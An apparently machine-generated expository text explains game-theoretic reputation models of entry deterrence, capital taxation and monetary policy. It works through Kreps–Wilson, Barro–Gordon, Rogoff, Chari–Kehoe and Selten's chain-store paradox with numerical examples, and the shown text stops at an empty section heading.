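# Reputation models of entry deterrence, capital taxation and monetary policy

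## The commitment problem in entry, taxation and inflation

Reputation models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They describe a player who deals with others repeatedly and whose record shapes what they expect. Three classic applications come from economics. An established firm wants rivals to believe that it will answer any entry into its market with a price war. A government wants savers to believe that it will tax them lightly and not seize their savings. A central bank wants the public to believe that it will keep inflation low. In each case the belief changes what other people do, but when the time comes to act, the firm, government or central bank would be better off, at least for that period, breaking its promise.

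Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a firm can deter rivals for a long time if the rivals see even a small chance that it is the kind that always fights entrants. Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, applied the idea to central banks. Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, applied it to taxation and let the government's character change unobserved.

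All of these models repeat a one-period game, called the stage game. The incumbent firm, government or central bank is the long-run player, which plays in every period and cares about the future. The entrants, savers or price setters are short-run players, who respond only to what they expect in the current period. Short-run players can live for many periods, as Phelan's households do. Each household is too small to affect the government's behaviour on its own, so it has no reason to look beyond the current period.

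### Three stage games

In the entry game, the rival moves first and either enters or stays out. If it enters, the incumbent either acquiesces and shares the market or fights. Kreps and Wilson give the incumbent a payoff of a if the rival stays out, 0 if it acquiesces and −1 if it fights. The rival gets 0 if it stays out, b if it enters unopposed and b − 1 if it enters and the incumbent fights. From here on, a = 2 and b = 1/2.

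Once a rival has entered, the incumbent earns 0 by acquiescing and −1 by fighting, so it acquiesces. The rival foresees this and enters, because it earns 1/2 by entering and 0 by staying out. This is the discretionary outcome, which occurs when everyone knows that the long-run player chooses freely and each period stands on its own. If the incumbent could commit beforehand to fighting, the rival would get −1/2 from entering, so it would stay out and the incumbent would earn 2. The action to which a long-run player would most like to commit is its Stackelberg action, and its payoff when others respond to that commitment is its Stackelberg payoff. The temptation is the gain from dropping that action at the moment of choice, which here is 1, the difference between the payoffs from acquiescing and fighting. A rival who is unsure what the incumbent will do enters if it thinks the probability of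 a fight is below b, which is one half here.

In the tax game, households move first and simultaneously. Each can produce a good worth q at a cost c, or do nothing. The government then sees how many have produced and either taxes the output at a rate τ or takes all of it. With q = 1, c = 0.3 and τ = 0.25, a household that produces ends up with 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 under the normal tax and −0.3 under confiscation. The government collects 0.25 or 1 from each producer. Once the goods exist it prefers 1, so nobody produces and it collects nothing. If it were bound to the normal rate, it would collect 0.25 from every household, though confiscation would bring in another 0.75 from each. Producing is worthwhile as long as the chance of confiscation is no higher than 1 − c/((1 − τ)q), or 0.6 in this example. Phelan assumes that the government sets a tax rate even when nobody produces, because a household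 needs to know what would happen if it alone produced before it can decide to do nothing.

In the inflation game the public moves first by forming an expectation, and the central bank then chooses inflation, π. The bank's cost for the period is

(g/2)π² − h(π − expected π).

The central bank's loss is gπ²/2 − h(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation the public expects. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises, and the second is the benefit of surprise inflation. At the margin, more inflation adds gπ to the loss and subtracts h, so the bank does best at π = h/g whatever the public expects. If h/g is 10%, the public expects 10%, so there is no surprise and the loss is h²/(2g). If the bank were bound to zero inflation, its loss would be 0. If the public expected zero and the bank then chose 10%, its loss would be −h²/(2g). In units of h²/g,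 the loss is therefore 1/2 under discretion, 0 under commitment and −1/2 from cheating, and the temptation to cheat rather than keep the commitment is 1/2.

The policymaker in this model shares the public's preferences but still wants to surprise it. Barro and Gordon (1983), whose *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* is the source of this cost function, attribute this to distortions already in the economy. Income taxes and unemployment benefits hold employment below its efficient level, and surprise inflation raises it. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. With about $1 trillion of US debt outstanding in 1981, one per cent of surprise inflation was worth some $10 billion to the government, compared with the $8 billion it raised that year by creating money. Barro and Gordon compare this gain to an unexpected levy on capital, so the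 inflation game closely resembles the tax game. They are less confident about the cost of inflation, the other half of the function, and admit that economists had no very convincing explanation for it.

| | Entry | Taxation | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves first | Rival | Households | Public, by forming expectations |
| Promise | Fight any entrant | Tax at 25% | Zero inflation |
| Discretionary outcome | Entry without a fight; incumbent earns 0 | No production; government collects 0 | 10% inflation, fully expected; cost 1/2 |
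| Stackelberg outcome | No entry; incumbent earns 2 | Everyone produces; government collects 0.25 | Zero inflation, fully expected; cost 0 |
| Temptation | 1, once a rival has entered | 0.75 | 1/2 |

The incumbent threatens to harm people, while the other two long-run players promise to spare them. A rival that believes the threat gives up the 1/2 it could have made, whereas a household that rightly trusts the government gains 0.45. This difference matters a good deal to whether anyone else should want the commitment to succeed, but it doesn't change the long-run player's problem, which depends on its payoffs and on how others respond. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) therefore puts all three games in the class where the Stackelberg action is not the best reply to the response it brings about, and the Stackelberg payoff exceeds the lowest payoff to which the short-run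 players could hold the long-run player.

The entry game needs a small change to have the same commitment problem as the taxation and inflation games. In Kreps and Wilson's version, an incumbent whose threat works never has to act on it, so it gives up nothing as long as rivals believe the threat. The government and the central bank, when people trust them, must forgo 0.75 and 1/2 respectively in every period to keep their promises. In Li and Pei's version, the incumbent and its rival choose simultaneously, and low prices reduce the incumbent's payoff even if nobody enters. Kreps and Wilson also considered simultaneous moves and found that, with some doubt about the incumbent's payoffs, the equilibrium is almost the same as with sequential moves.

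### Plans that nobody carries out

The general point behind the tax and inflation games comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose that a government decides in period 1 what policy it will follow in period 2. People take that policy into account when they make their period 1 decisions, so the best plan has to consider both the policy's effects in period 2 and how expecting it affects decisions in period 1. Once period 2 arrives, those earlier decisions can no longer change. A government that chooses the best policy afresh at that point ignores the effect on them and, unless that effect is zero, departs from its own plan. In the tax game, moving from a 25% tax to confiscation raises another 0.75 per household if production is taken as given, but the prospect of confiscation reduces production to zero.

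Their more everyday example is a flood plain. A government would rather have no houses there, but if houses go up, it will want to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build there. Patents raise the same issue. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it, but hardly anyone thinks patent policy should be based on that.

The commitment problem arises even though Kydland and Prescott's policymaker considers the whole future at every step, because nothing makes tomorrow's policymaker weigh how its choices affect what people decide today. The problem does not require a greedy ruler or a divided public. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households.

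### Selten's chain store

A firm with many markets might solve the commitment problem by fighting the first few entrants to deter the rest. Reinhard Selten examined this idea in 1978 with a game that Rosenthal (1981) sets out in detail in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town, one competitor gets a single chance to enter, in order from town 1 to town 20, and everyone sees what has happened so far. In Selten's version, the chain earns 5 in a town where nobody enters, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it fights. The ranking is the same as in the entry game above, so the argument can use 2, 0 and −1 instead.

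In town 20, the last town, no later competitor is watching, so the chain would lose 1 by fighting and gain nothing. It therefore acquiesces, and competitor 20, who can work this out, enters. In town 19, the chain could gain from a fight only by keeping competitor 20 out, but competitor 20 will enter whatever happens there. So the chain acquiesces and competitor 19 enters. In town 18, a fight would have to deter competitor 19 or 20, and both enter regardless. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies in every earlier town, back to town 1. Every competitor enters, the chain never fights, and it earns 0 in total, whereas it would have earned 37 if one fight in town 1 had scared off everyone else.

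Selten called this a paradox because deterrence seemed to him the more plausible outcome. Trockel (1986), in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, uses Selten's numbers to show why. Suppose the chain has fought seven entrants in a row, and competitor 8 must decide whether to still trust the proof. If competitors 8 to 16 all stay out, the chain makes 9 × 5 = 45 in those markets, which is already more than the 40 it would get by sharing all 20, so the fighting would have been quite sensible.

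Rosenthal objects to the certainty at the last step, because people are rarely certain that others will act in their own best interest. If competitors allow for a small chance of a fight in town 20, the chain has a little to gain from fighting in town 19, which makes a fight there somewhat more likely. These doubts can compound on the way back to town 1 until most of the early competitors stay out. Kreps and Wilson locate the weakness in what the players know about each other. Selten's argument requires common knowledge that the chain would rather not fight, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Paul Milgrom pointed out to them that deterrence can survive even when every competitor knows the chain's payoffs, provided that each is unsure whether the others know.

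A known last period undoes the tax and inflation promises by the same route. Take a government with 20 periods in office. In period 20 it will confiscate whatever it finds, since 1 exceeds 0.25 and no later revenue is at stake, so households produce nothing in period 20. Restraint in period 19 could pay only through production in period 20, and there will be none. The government would therefore confiscate in period 19 as well, and in every period before it. A central bank in its last period chooses 10% inflation and the public expects 10%. Nothing the bank does one period earlier can lower that expectation, so it chooses 10% then too. Barro gives this unravelling as one of his two reasons for moving on from his work with Gordon, which needed a game without an end. (The other was that the earlier model had more than one equilibrium.)

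### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

These proofs all assume that everyone knows the long-run player's type. Kreps and Wilson, Barro, and Phelan instead allow for two types. A commitment type always takes the promised action, because it likes to fight (Kreps and Wilson), can bind itself (Barro) or has no choice (Phelan). A strategic type, which the original papers call weak, uncommitted or opportunistic, chooses freely and keeps the promise only when that is in its interest. The short-run players cannot see the type. The long-run player's reputation, μ, is the probability they assign to facing the commitment type, and its starting value is μ₀.

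Reputation changes by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose reputation μ is 0.2 and a strategic incumbent would fight an entrant with probability s = 0.25. Out of 100 incumbents, 20 are committed and all fight, as do 20 of the 80 strategic ones. Half of the 40 that fight are therefore committed, so a fight raises reputation from 0.2 to 0.5. In general, reputation after a fight is μ/(μ + (1 − μ)s). If the incumbent acquiesces, reputation falls to 0, because a committed incumbent never would. How much people learn from a fight depends on s. A fight would leave reputation at 0.2 if strategic incumbents always fought, and raise it to 1 if they never did.

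The same two numbers give different results in the three games. The long-run player keeps its promise with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 and breaks it with probability 0.6. In the entry game, a rival enters because 0.4 is below one half. In the taxation game, 0.6 is exactly the risk at which a household is indifferent between producing and not producing. In the inflation game, the public expects inflation of 0.6 × 10% = 6%.

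A strategic type that keeps its word a quarter of the time is mixing, which means choosing at random with set probabilities. A player mixes only when it is indifferent between the actions. Checking for indifference requires comparing a gain today with a loss later, and the discount factor, δ, is the weight on a payoff one period later. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 2 in the next period counts as 1.8 now, and a patient player has δ close to 1. Indifference does not explain why a player would choose the particular probabilities that the equilibrium needs. Barro raises this problem and answers only that no other choice would serve the policymaker better.

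A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. This requirement is too weak for the one-period entry game, because it allows an equilibrium in which the rival stays out for fear of a fight that the incumbent would never start. Kreps and Wilson therefore use sequential equilibrium, which requires every choice to be optimal wherever a player might have to make it, including in situations that never arise in equilibrium. It also requires beliefs to follow Bayes' rule where the rule applies. The rule does not apply if both types were certain to fight and the incumbent acquiesces anyway, because that event had probability zero. Kreps and Wilson then set reputation to 0, and they note that some, but not all, other values would also work.

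Phelan uses Markov perfect equilibrium, in which behaviour depends on the past only through the current reputation. (Kreps and Wilson's solution also has this property, although their definition does not require it.) If everyone knows that the government is strategic and will remain so, its reputation stays at 0. Households then have nothing else on which to base their behaviour, so they never produce, even in a game with no last period. The restriction rules out any understanding by which people trust a government that has behaved well and withdraw their trust after a breach, which Barro and Gordon's 1983 model relies on.

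## Reputation without hidden types: the threat of lost trust in a game with no end

In Barro and Gordon's 1983 model, everyone knows what the central bank wants, so its reputation consists only of what people expect it to do. If the bank creates surprise inflation, people expect higher inflation afterward, so it weighs the gain from a surprise against the effect on later expectations. Game theorists call the public's response a trigger strategy, and Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, traces this one to James Friedman's 1971 work on repeated games.

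### One period of distrust

The bank announces an inflation rate, π*. If inflation in the last period matched what people expected, they expect π*. If it didn't, they expect the discretionary rate h/g, or 10%, and the bank delivers it. Oddly, delivering this high inflation restores trust one period later, because it matches what people expected. If the bank surprised them with zero inflation instead, they would go on expecting 10%.

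Suppose people expect π*. The bank's loss is gπ*²/2 if it keeps its word and h²/(2g) − h(h/g − π*) if it cheats by choosing h/g. The temptation is the difference between the two, which simplifies to

(g/2)(h/g − π*)².

In the next period the bank pays for cheating with the discretionary loss of h²/(2g) in place of gπ*²/2. Discounted to the present, this punishment is

δ(g/2)[(h/g)² − π*²].

The bank keeps its word if the punishment is at least as large as the temptation. Dividing both by (g/2)(h/g − π*) leaves h/g − π* ≤ δ(h/g + π*), so the lowest inflation that the bank can sustain is

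π* = (h/g)(1 − δ)/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9 this rate is about 0.53%, and with δ = 0.5 it is 3.3%. The bank cannot sustain zero inflation for any δ below 1. If people expect zero inflation, the bank gains 1/2 by cheating, in units of h²/g, and loses 1/2 a period later, which counts for only 0.45 now when δ = 0.9. A little inflation closes this gap because it does little harm but immediately leaves less room for a surprise. At 0.53% the temptation and the punishment are both about 0.449, and the bank's loss per period is about 0.0014, compared with 1/2 under discretion. With a different loss function, zero inflation might be sustainable. Barro and Gordon expect inflation to rise in wartime partly because a government at war puts less weight on the future.

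The benefit of a surprise, h, can also change from period to period. The bank sees its current value before acting, but people form their expectations without knowing it. Suppose h/g is 5% in quiet periods and 15% in emergencies, and the two are equally likely. With δ = 0.9, the best sustainable rule has 5.5% inflation in emergencies and prices falling by 4.5% in quiet periods. The falling prices do harm when they come, because inflation is then lower than people expected. But without them people would expect higher inflation, so inflation in an emergency would surprise them less, when a surprise is worth most.

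### Longer distrust, and the other two games

If people never trust the bank again after a lapse, the punishment grows by a factor of 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 at δ = 0.9. The lowest sustainable inflation becomes (h/g)(1 − 2δ), or zero once δ reaches 1/2. At δ = 0.9, two periods of distrust are enough for zero inflation. Barro and Gordon call the permanent version a form of "capital punishment" and note that it always looks attractive in their model because the bank never lapses, so the punishment never happens. If inflation also depended on events outside the bank's control, people would sometimes punish a bank that had done nothing wrong, and a shorter punishment would probably be better.

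*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1981) gives the parallel result for an incumbent facing an endless line of rivals. As long as the incumbent has never shared a market, rivals stay out, and it would fight any that entered. Once it has shared, every later rival enters and the incumbent shares with all of them. In the running example, a fight costs 1 now and protects an income of 2 in every later market, so fighting pays if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

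In the tax game, a government that confiscates gains 0.75 per household today and loses 0.25 in each period in which nobody produces. One period of distrust is never enough to deter it, but permanent distrust is enough if δ is at least 3/4. In all three games, for permanent distrust to deter deviation, δ must be at least the immediate gain from deviating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period of distrust.

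| Keeping the promise in full | Entry | Inflation | Taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| Loss per period of distrust | 2 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Lowest δ with one period of distrust | 1/2 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Lowest δ with permanent distrust | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Periods of distrust needed at δ = 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Chari and Kehoe (1990), in *Sustainable Plans*, study capital taxation by a government that cares only about its citizens' welfare. In each period people consume or invest what they have. The government then taxes capital and labour to pay for a fixed amount of spending, and people decide how much to work. If investment doubles people's money, a government that could commit to tax rates in advance would tax capital at 50%, the highest rate at which people still invest everything, and raise the rest from labour. But once people have invested, taxing capital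 discourages nothing, while taxing labour still discourages work. People foresee that the government would then take all the capital in order to tax labour less, so they invest nothing.

Chari and Kehoe prove that no equilibrium is worse than this one, so it is the strongest threat available. A path of taxes and investment can therefore last exactly when people are willing to follow it and the government, at every date, does at least as well by continuing as by making its best one-time deviation and then facing zero investment for ever. With enough patience, even the outcome under commitment meets both conditions. In their numerical example, a δ of about 0.1 is enough, far below the 3/4 in the tax game above, because this government gains only a lighter tax on labour from confiscation.

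Farhi and Werning (2008), in *The Political Economy of Nonlinear Capital Taxation*, apply the same mechanism to elected governments and citizens who differ in productivity. Each government is tempted to redistribute accumulated wealth. It holds back because breaking with existing policy would make people pessimistic about later policy, and they would be right. The temptation grows with inequality, so the best credible policy taxes capital progressively to keep inequality from growing too far. Farhi and Werning also describe a 2007 model by Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski with a self-interested ruler. The distortions from the ruler's self-interest disappear in the long run if the ruler is as patient as the citizens, but a less patient ruler keeps taxing capital forever.

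### The folk theorem

Results of this kind are folk theorems, which state that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) proved the version for one long-run player facing short-run players. Short-run players always choose their best reply for the current period, which sets a lower and an upper bound on the long-run player's average payoff.

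The lower limit is the worst payoff to which short-run players can hold the long-run player while still choosing best replies. For each mix of actions the long-run player might use, and each best reply to it, some action in the mix earns the long-run player the least. The upper limit is the highest of these least payoffs. Every payoff between the two limits is possible in equilibrium if δ is close enough to 1, and no payoff above the upper limit is possible at any δ below 1.

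In the tax game the limits are 0 and 0.25. The government can't raise its average above 0.25 by confiscating at random, because households see only what it did and not the probabilities behind it. A government that mixes must be indifferent between the two actions, so each confiscation has to reduce its later revenue by 0.75, which cancels the gain. If households could check the probabilities afterwards, a patient government could confiscate with probability 0.6. Households would still produce, and it would collect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7 on average.

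### Two weaknesses

The two weaknesses that led Barro to move on from this approach in 1986 are not equally serious.

Barro and Gordon's equilibrium can survive in a game that ends, provided that nobody knows when. If each period has a one-in-ten chance of being the last, a δ of 0.9 effectively becomes 0.81, and the lowest inflation that one period of distrust can sustain rises from 0.53% to 1.05%. A known last period unravels the equilibrium, but Rogoff shows that a policymaker with a fixed term may avoid this if they care even slightly about what happens afterwards. Inflation in the final period is then just below the discretionary rate. This gives the policymaker a little more to lose in the period before, so inflation can be lower in that period, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. If the term is long enough, inflation can be very low at the start.

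The multiplicity of equilibria is a harder problem to solve. With δ = 0.9 and one period of distrust, any inflation rate from 0.53% to 10% is an equilibrium if people expect it, and each length of distrust has its own range. Milgrom and Roberts find uncountably many equilibria in the endless entry game. In one equilibrium of the running example, the incumbent defends only every tenth market. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that the theory has no real predictive power in this setting. The theory also fails to explain price wars, since in these equilibria a successful threat means that no fight takes place.

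Rogoff adds equilibria with harsher punishments. Suppose that after a lapse people expect 10.6% inflation until the bank delivers it. The bank would prefer 10% in that period, but it delivers 10.6% to bring expectations back down. At δ = 0.9, the threat of one such period is just strong enough to sustain zero inflation. Rogoff doesn't find such punishments especially plausible, but they show that whether the bank can sustain zero inflation here depends on what people would expect after a lapse, which nobody would ever observe because the lapse never happens.

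### Who chooses the equilibrium?

Rogoff's main objection is that these models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem". Each member of the public is too small to affect inflation and wants only to forecast it correctly. If everyone else expects 0.53% and the bank will deliver it, then 0.53% is the right forecast, but the same is true of 10%. For the bank to face any threat, millions of people who never consult each other must settle on the same inflation rate, length of distrust and severity of punishment. Rogoff complains that economists often analyse the best equilibrium without explaining how the public would arrive at it.

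Barro and Gordon answer that the central bank chooses the inflation rate by announcing it at the start. People judge the bank's performance against that rate as long as it is one the bank would actually keep to, so the bank announces the lowest sustainable rate. This selects an inflation rate for a given length of distrust, but Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine that length. Rogoff doesn't think an announcement can select even the inflation rate. A bank that intended to cheat would make the same announcement, so people have little reason to listen unless the bank also takes some concrete step. It might, for instance, fix the exchange rate under an arrangement in which abandoning the fixed rate would also end a tariff agreement. But that changes the game, and the bank no longer relies on reputation alone.

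As a more general answer, Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that when there is only one long-run player, the equilibrium that player likes best is a natural candidate for the solution. They find some support for this in models where the short-run players are slightly unsure of the long-run player's payoffs. Without that doubt, it is only a suggestion, and Rogoff's question about how the public would come to hold the right expectations remains unanswered.

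Rogoff would look for restrictions on what people can plausibly believe. In Barro and Gordon's model, inflation slightly above the announced rate destroys trust as completely as inflation far above it. If small changes in inflation could cause only small changes in expectations, many of the equilibria would disappear, though he warns that the good ones might disappear too. He thinks that until someone solves this problem, it is too early to conclude that reputation makes legal limits on monetary policy unnecessary.

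Barro and Gordon knew in 1983 that uncertainty about the policymaker's preferences could sometimes produce a single equilibrium. They did not take that approach because they had nothing interesting to say about why policymakers' preferences would differ.

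## How a small doubt deters entry: the Kreps–Wilson model

A year earlier, Kreps and Wilson had used the same kind of uncertainty to study an incumbent firm. In their model, entrants don't know whether the incumbent minds a price war. With probability μ₀ it is a commitment type, which Kreps and Wilson call strong. Once a rival has entered, a strong incumbent gets 0 by fighting and −1 by acquiescing, so it prefers to fight. Otherwise the incumbent is strategic and has the usual payoffs of −1 from fighting and 0 from acquiescing. Entrants might be unsure about the incumbent's costs, or about whether its owner enjoys being tough.

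The rest of the game is Selten's, with N markets and no discounting. Kreps and Wilson number the markets backwards, so entrant N moves first, entrant 1 moves last, and n markets are left to play at stage n. The examples still use a = 2 for the incumbent's payoff when a rival stays out and b = 1/2 for the rival's payoff from entering unopposed.

### Solving the game from the last market

At stage 1 there is no later entrant to deter, so a strategic incumbent acquiesces. Only a strong incumbent fights, so the chance of a fight equals the incumbent's reputation, μ. Entrant 1's expected payoff from entering is b − μ, so it enters if μ is below b and stays out if μ is above b.

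Now suppose entrant 2 has entered at stage 2. If μ is above b, a strategic incumbent can keep μ above b by fighting, as a strong one would. Entrant 1 then stays out. The incumbent therefore fights for certain, because it loses 1 by fighting and gains 2 when entrant 1 stays out.

If μ is below b, the strategic incumbent must mix between fighting and acquiescing. If it always fought, entrant 1 would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so the incumbent would lose 1 by fighting. If it never fought, a fight would prove that the incumbent was strong. Entrant 1 would then stay out, so a strategic incumbent could gain 2 at a cost of 1 by fighting. For the incumbent to be willing to mix, the expected later gain from fighting must equal its cost of 1. This requires entrant 1 to mix too, which it does only if the incumbent's reputation after a fight is exactly b.

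Each player's mixing probability comes from the other player's indifference:

- Entrant 1 stays out with probability 1/a, because a × 1/a = 1 just repays the incumbent for the fight.
- The strategic incumbent fights with the probability that raises reputation from μ to b, the level at which entrant 1 is indifferent. By Bayes' rule this is μ(1 − b)/((1 − μ)b).

The total probability that an incumbent of either type fights entrant 2 is μ/b. Entrant 2 enters if this probability is below b, or equivalently if μ is below b². Entrant 2 is easier to deter than entrant 1 because some strategic incumbents fight at stage 2 and none do at stage 1.

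The same steps work for every earlier market. Entrant n stays out if μ is above bⁿ and enters if μ is below it. If μ equals bⁿ, it stays out with probability 1/a. A strategic incumbent fights for certain if μ is at least bⁿ⁻¹, and otherwise fights with probability

s = μ(1 − bⁿ⁻¹)/((1 − μ)bⁿ⁻¹).

When the incumbent mixes in this way, a fight raises its reputation to exactly bⁿ⁻¹, the next entrant's threshold. If the incumbent acquiesces, its reputation falls to 0 and stays there. If nobody enters, others learn nothing new about the incumbent, so its reputation doesn't change.

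When the incumbent's reputation is exactly at the threshold, the entrant stays out with probability 1/a at every stage, because a strategic incumbent in that position always expects 1 from the rest of the game. The incumbent collects a if the entrant stays out, but expects nothing after that, because its reputation hasn't changed and the next entrant, whose threshold is higher, enters. Fighting therefore costs the incumbent 1 and brings it to the threshold, where it expects 1 from the remaining stages.

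### A one-in-ten chance that the incumbent is strong

In their example, Kreps and Wilson set b = 1/2 and μ₀ = 1/10. The thresholds, counting back from the last market, are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Since 1/10 lies between 1/8 and 1/16, entrant 4 and all earlier entrants stay out, and entrant 3 enters. The table shows the case where the incumbent fights every entry.

| Stage | Entry threshold | Reputation | Strategic incumbent fights with probability | Chance of a fight, both types | Entrant |
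|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and earlier | 1/32 or lower | 1/10 | 1 | 1 | Stays out |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/10 | 7/9 | 0.8 | Stays out |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/10 | 1/3 | 0.4 | Enters |
| 2, after a fight at 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.5 | Enters half the time |
| 1, after fights at 3 and 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 | Enters half the time |

With 100 such incumbents, 10 of them strong, no rival enters until stage 3, when one enters against all 100. The 10 strong incumbents fight, and so do 30 of the 90 strategic ones. The other 60 reveal that they are strategic by not fighting, so their last two rivals enter unopposed. A quarter of the 40 that fought are strong, which leaves entrant 2 indifferent between entering and staying out. It enters against 20 of the 40, of which 5 are strong and 15 strategic. All 5 strong incumbents and 5 of the strategic ones fight, so the reputation of these ten rises to 1/2. Entrant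 1 then enters against half of the ten, and only the strong ones fight.

Entrant 1 enters against all 20 incumbents that entrant 2 left alone, because their reputation is still 1/4, which is too low to deter entry. Oddly, an incumbent's last market is safer if entrant 2 entered and was fought than if entrant 2 stayed out.

A strategic incumbent with 20 markets earns 2 in each of the first 17 and expects to earn 0 from the last three, for a total of 34. It earns the 34 without fighting, since price wars can break out only in the last three markets. In Selten's version, where there is no doubt about the incumbent's type, it earns 0 in total.

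### Why one in a thousand is enough

An entrant comes in only if it thinks the chance of a fight is at most b. If the incumbent then fights, Bayes' rule divides its reputation by that chance, so reputation grows by a factor of at least 1/b. With b = 1/2, it at least doubles. Starting from 1/1000, nine fights raise it to at least 0.512, which is enough to keep out even the last entrant, however many markets there are. With a long line of markets ahead, each worth 2, a strategic incumbent would accept the losses from nine fights. The early entrants know this and stay out, so the incumbent never has to take those losses.

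The recursion gives a threshold of 1/1024 at stage 10, just under 1/1000, so entrant 10 stays out. If it entered, it would face a fight with probability 0.512 and lose 0.012 on average. At stage 11 and earlier, a strategic incumbent would fight for certain.

Only the last three markets are exposed when the prior is one in ten, the last nine when it is one in a thousand, and the last 19 when it is one in a million. The incumbent's prize, a, doesn't affect these numbers as long as it exceeds 1, but the entrants' payoffs affect them greatly. If b were 0.9, so that an entrant had a lot to gain if the incumbent gave way and little to lose if it fought, a prior of one in a thousand would leave the last 65 markets exposed.

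The number of exposed markets depends on the prior but not on N, so their effect on the average payoff shrinks as N grows. With a prior of one in a thousand, the strategic incumbent's average payoff per market is 1.1 over 20 markets, 1.82 over 100 and 1.98 over 1,000. For any prior above zero, it approaches a, which is 2, as N grows. With a prior of exactly zero, it is 0 for every N, so in the limit any doubt raises the average payoff from 0 to 2.

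For a fixed number of markets, a small enough doubt has no effect. With 20 markets and b equal to one half, the first entrant enters if the prior is below b²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576, and a strategic incumbent then earns 0, as Selten found. In Selten's own game, which Trockel reproduces, a competitor gets 2 for unopposed entry, 1 for staying out and 0 for a fight, so b is also one half. Selten's conclusion for 20 towns therefore holds only if the competitors' doubt about the chain store is smaller than about one in a million.

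Kreps and Wilson apply this to the question of how a firm can make its threats credible. Earlier economists had asked what an incumbent could do in advance, such as building extra capacity, so that a price war would actually be its best response to entry. In a repeated game, such an investment only has to make a price war possible, and perhaps raise the probability that rivals assign to a price war being the incumbent's best response.

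### Which beliefs are plausible?

With the trigger strategies of 1983, the public had to settle on one of many equilibria. Kreps and Wilson obtain a nearly unique equilibrium, but they need more than the requirement that it be sequential. In their counterexample, there are two markets, b = 1/2, and the prior probability that the incumbent is strong is 2/3. Entrant 2 moves first and enters, and both types of incumbent acquiesce. Entrant 1 stays out if the incumbent acquiesced and enters if it fought.

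Nobody can gain by deviating from this equilibrium, even though it looks backwards. Both types acquiesce, so entrant 1 learns nothing from acquiescence, reputation stays at 2/3, and entrant 1 is right to stay out. A fight at stage 2 has probability zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't apply to it, and entrant 1 may believe anything after seeing one. Suppose it would take a fight as a sign of weakness and lower reputation to 1/4. A strong incumbent then does better by acquiescing, which loses it 1 at stage 2 but gains it 2 in the last market, for a total of 1, than by fighting twice, which would give it 0.

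Kreps and Wilson call such beliefs implausible, because a strong incumbent seems at least as likely as a weak one to start an unexpected fight. They require the incumbent's reputation to be at least as high after a history in which it fought in some markets as after an otherwise identical history in which it acquiesced in them. Under this condition, every sequential equilibrium leads to the same play unless the prior exactly equals one of the thresholds. The condition still leaves some freedom in choosing beliefs after events that never happen in equilibrium. In the one-in-ten example, the incumbent would still fight at the early stages if acquiescing reduced its reputation to 1/20 instead of 0, but not if acquiescing left its reputation above 1/16.

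The counterexample depends on a strong type that can choose to acquiesce. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that an action can be a player's best choice in each period taken alone without being its best choice in the repeated game. Dilmé and Kolb (2026), in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, instead assume a strong type that can only fight. They also add a public signal about the incumbent's type in each period, and their equilibrium is essentially unique without any condition on plausible beliefs. If the strong type has payoffs and can choose its action, the same outcome is still an equilibrium, and it is the only one if this type likes fighting enough. In the counterexample, if acquiescing reduced the strong incumbent's payoff by 3 instead of 1, a gain of 2 in the last market would never persuade it to acquiesce.

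Trockel doesn't want a single equilibrium. People differ in how sceptical, optimistic or stubborn they are, and he would rather have a theory of how they learn than a rule about which beliefs to exclude. He also shows that an incumbent can deter entry even when there is no doubt about its type. In his version, the chain store decides in advance how it would respond to entry, and the competitor chooses without seeing that plan. Staying out for fear of a fight is then a sequential equilibrium, even in a single market. However, this equilibrium fails a stricter test that allows for small mistakes by every player, so this form of deterrence is more fragile than Kreps and Wilson's.

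### An impatient incumbent

So far a payoff in the last market has counted as much as one in the first. If the incumbent instead discounts the future by a factor of δ per period, the thresholds stay the same as long as δ is above 1/a, which is 1/2 here, and only the entrants' mixing changes. A fight today has to bring in 1/δ tomorrow, so an indifferent entrant must stay out with probability 1/(δa). At δ = 0.9 that is 5/9 instead of 1/2.

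When δ is below 1/(a + 1), or 1/3, reputation does not deter entry. As with the trigger strategy in the endless game, the incumbent would lose more from a fight than it would gain, even if the fight kept out every later entrant. A strategic incumbent therefore acquiesces to the first entry, and entrants come in whenever μ is below b, as they would in a single market. Doubt about the incumbent's type makes deterrence by reputation possible in a game with a known end, but only if the incumbent is patient enough.

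If δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, the incumbent must keep out several rivals, not just one, to make up for the loss from a fight. Entrants still stay out when enough markets remain, but play near the end is more complicated. The same happens without discounting if a is below 1. Entrants near the end must then consider what happened in the previous few markets as well as the incumbent's current reputation.

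### When the entrant has a reputation too

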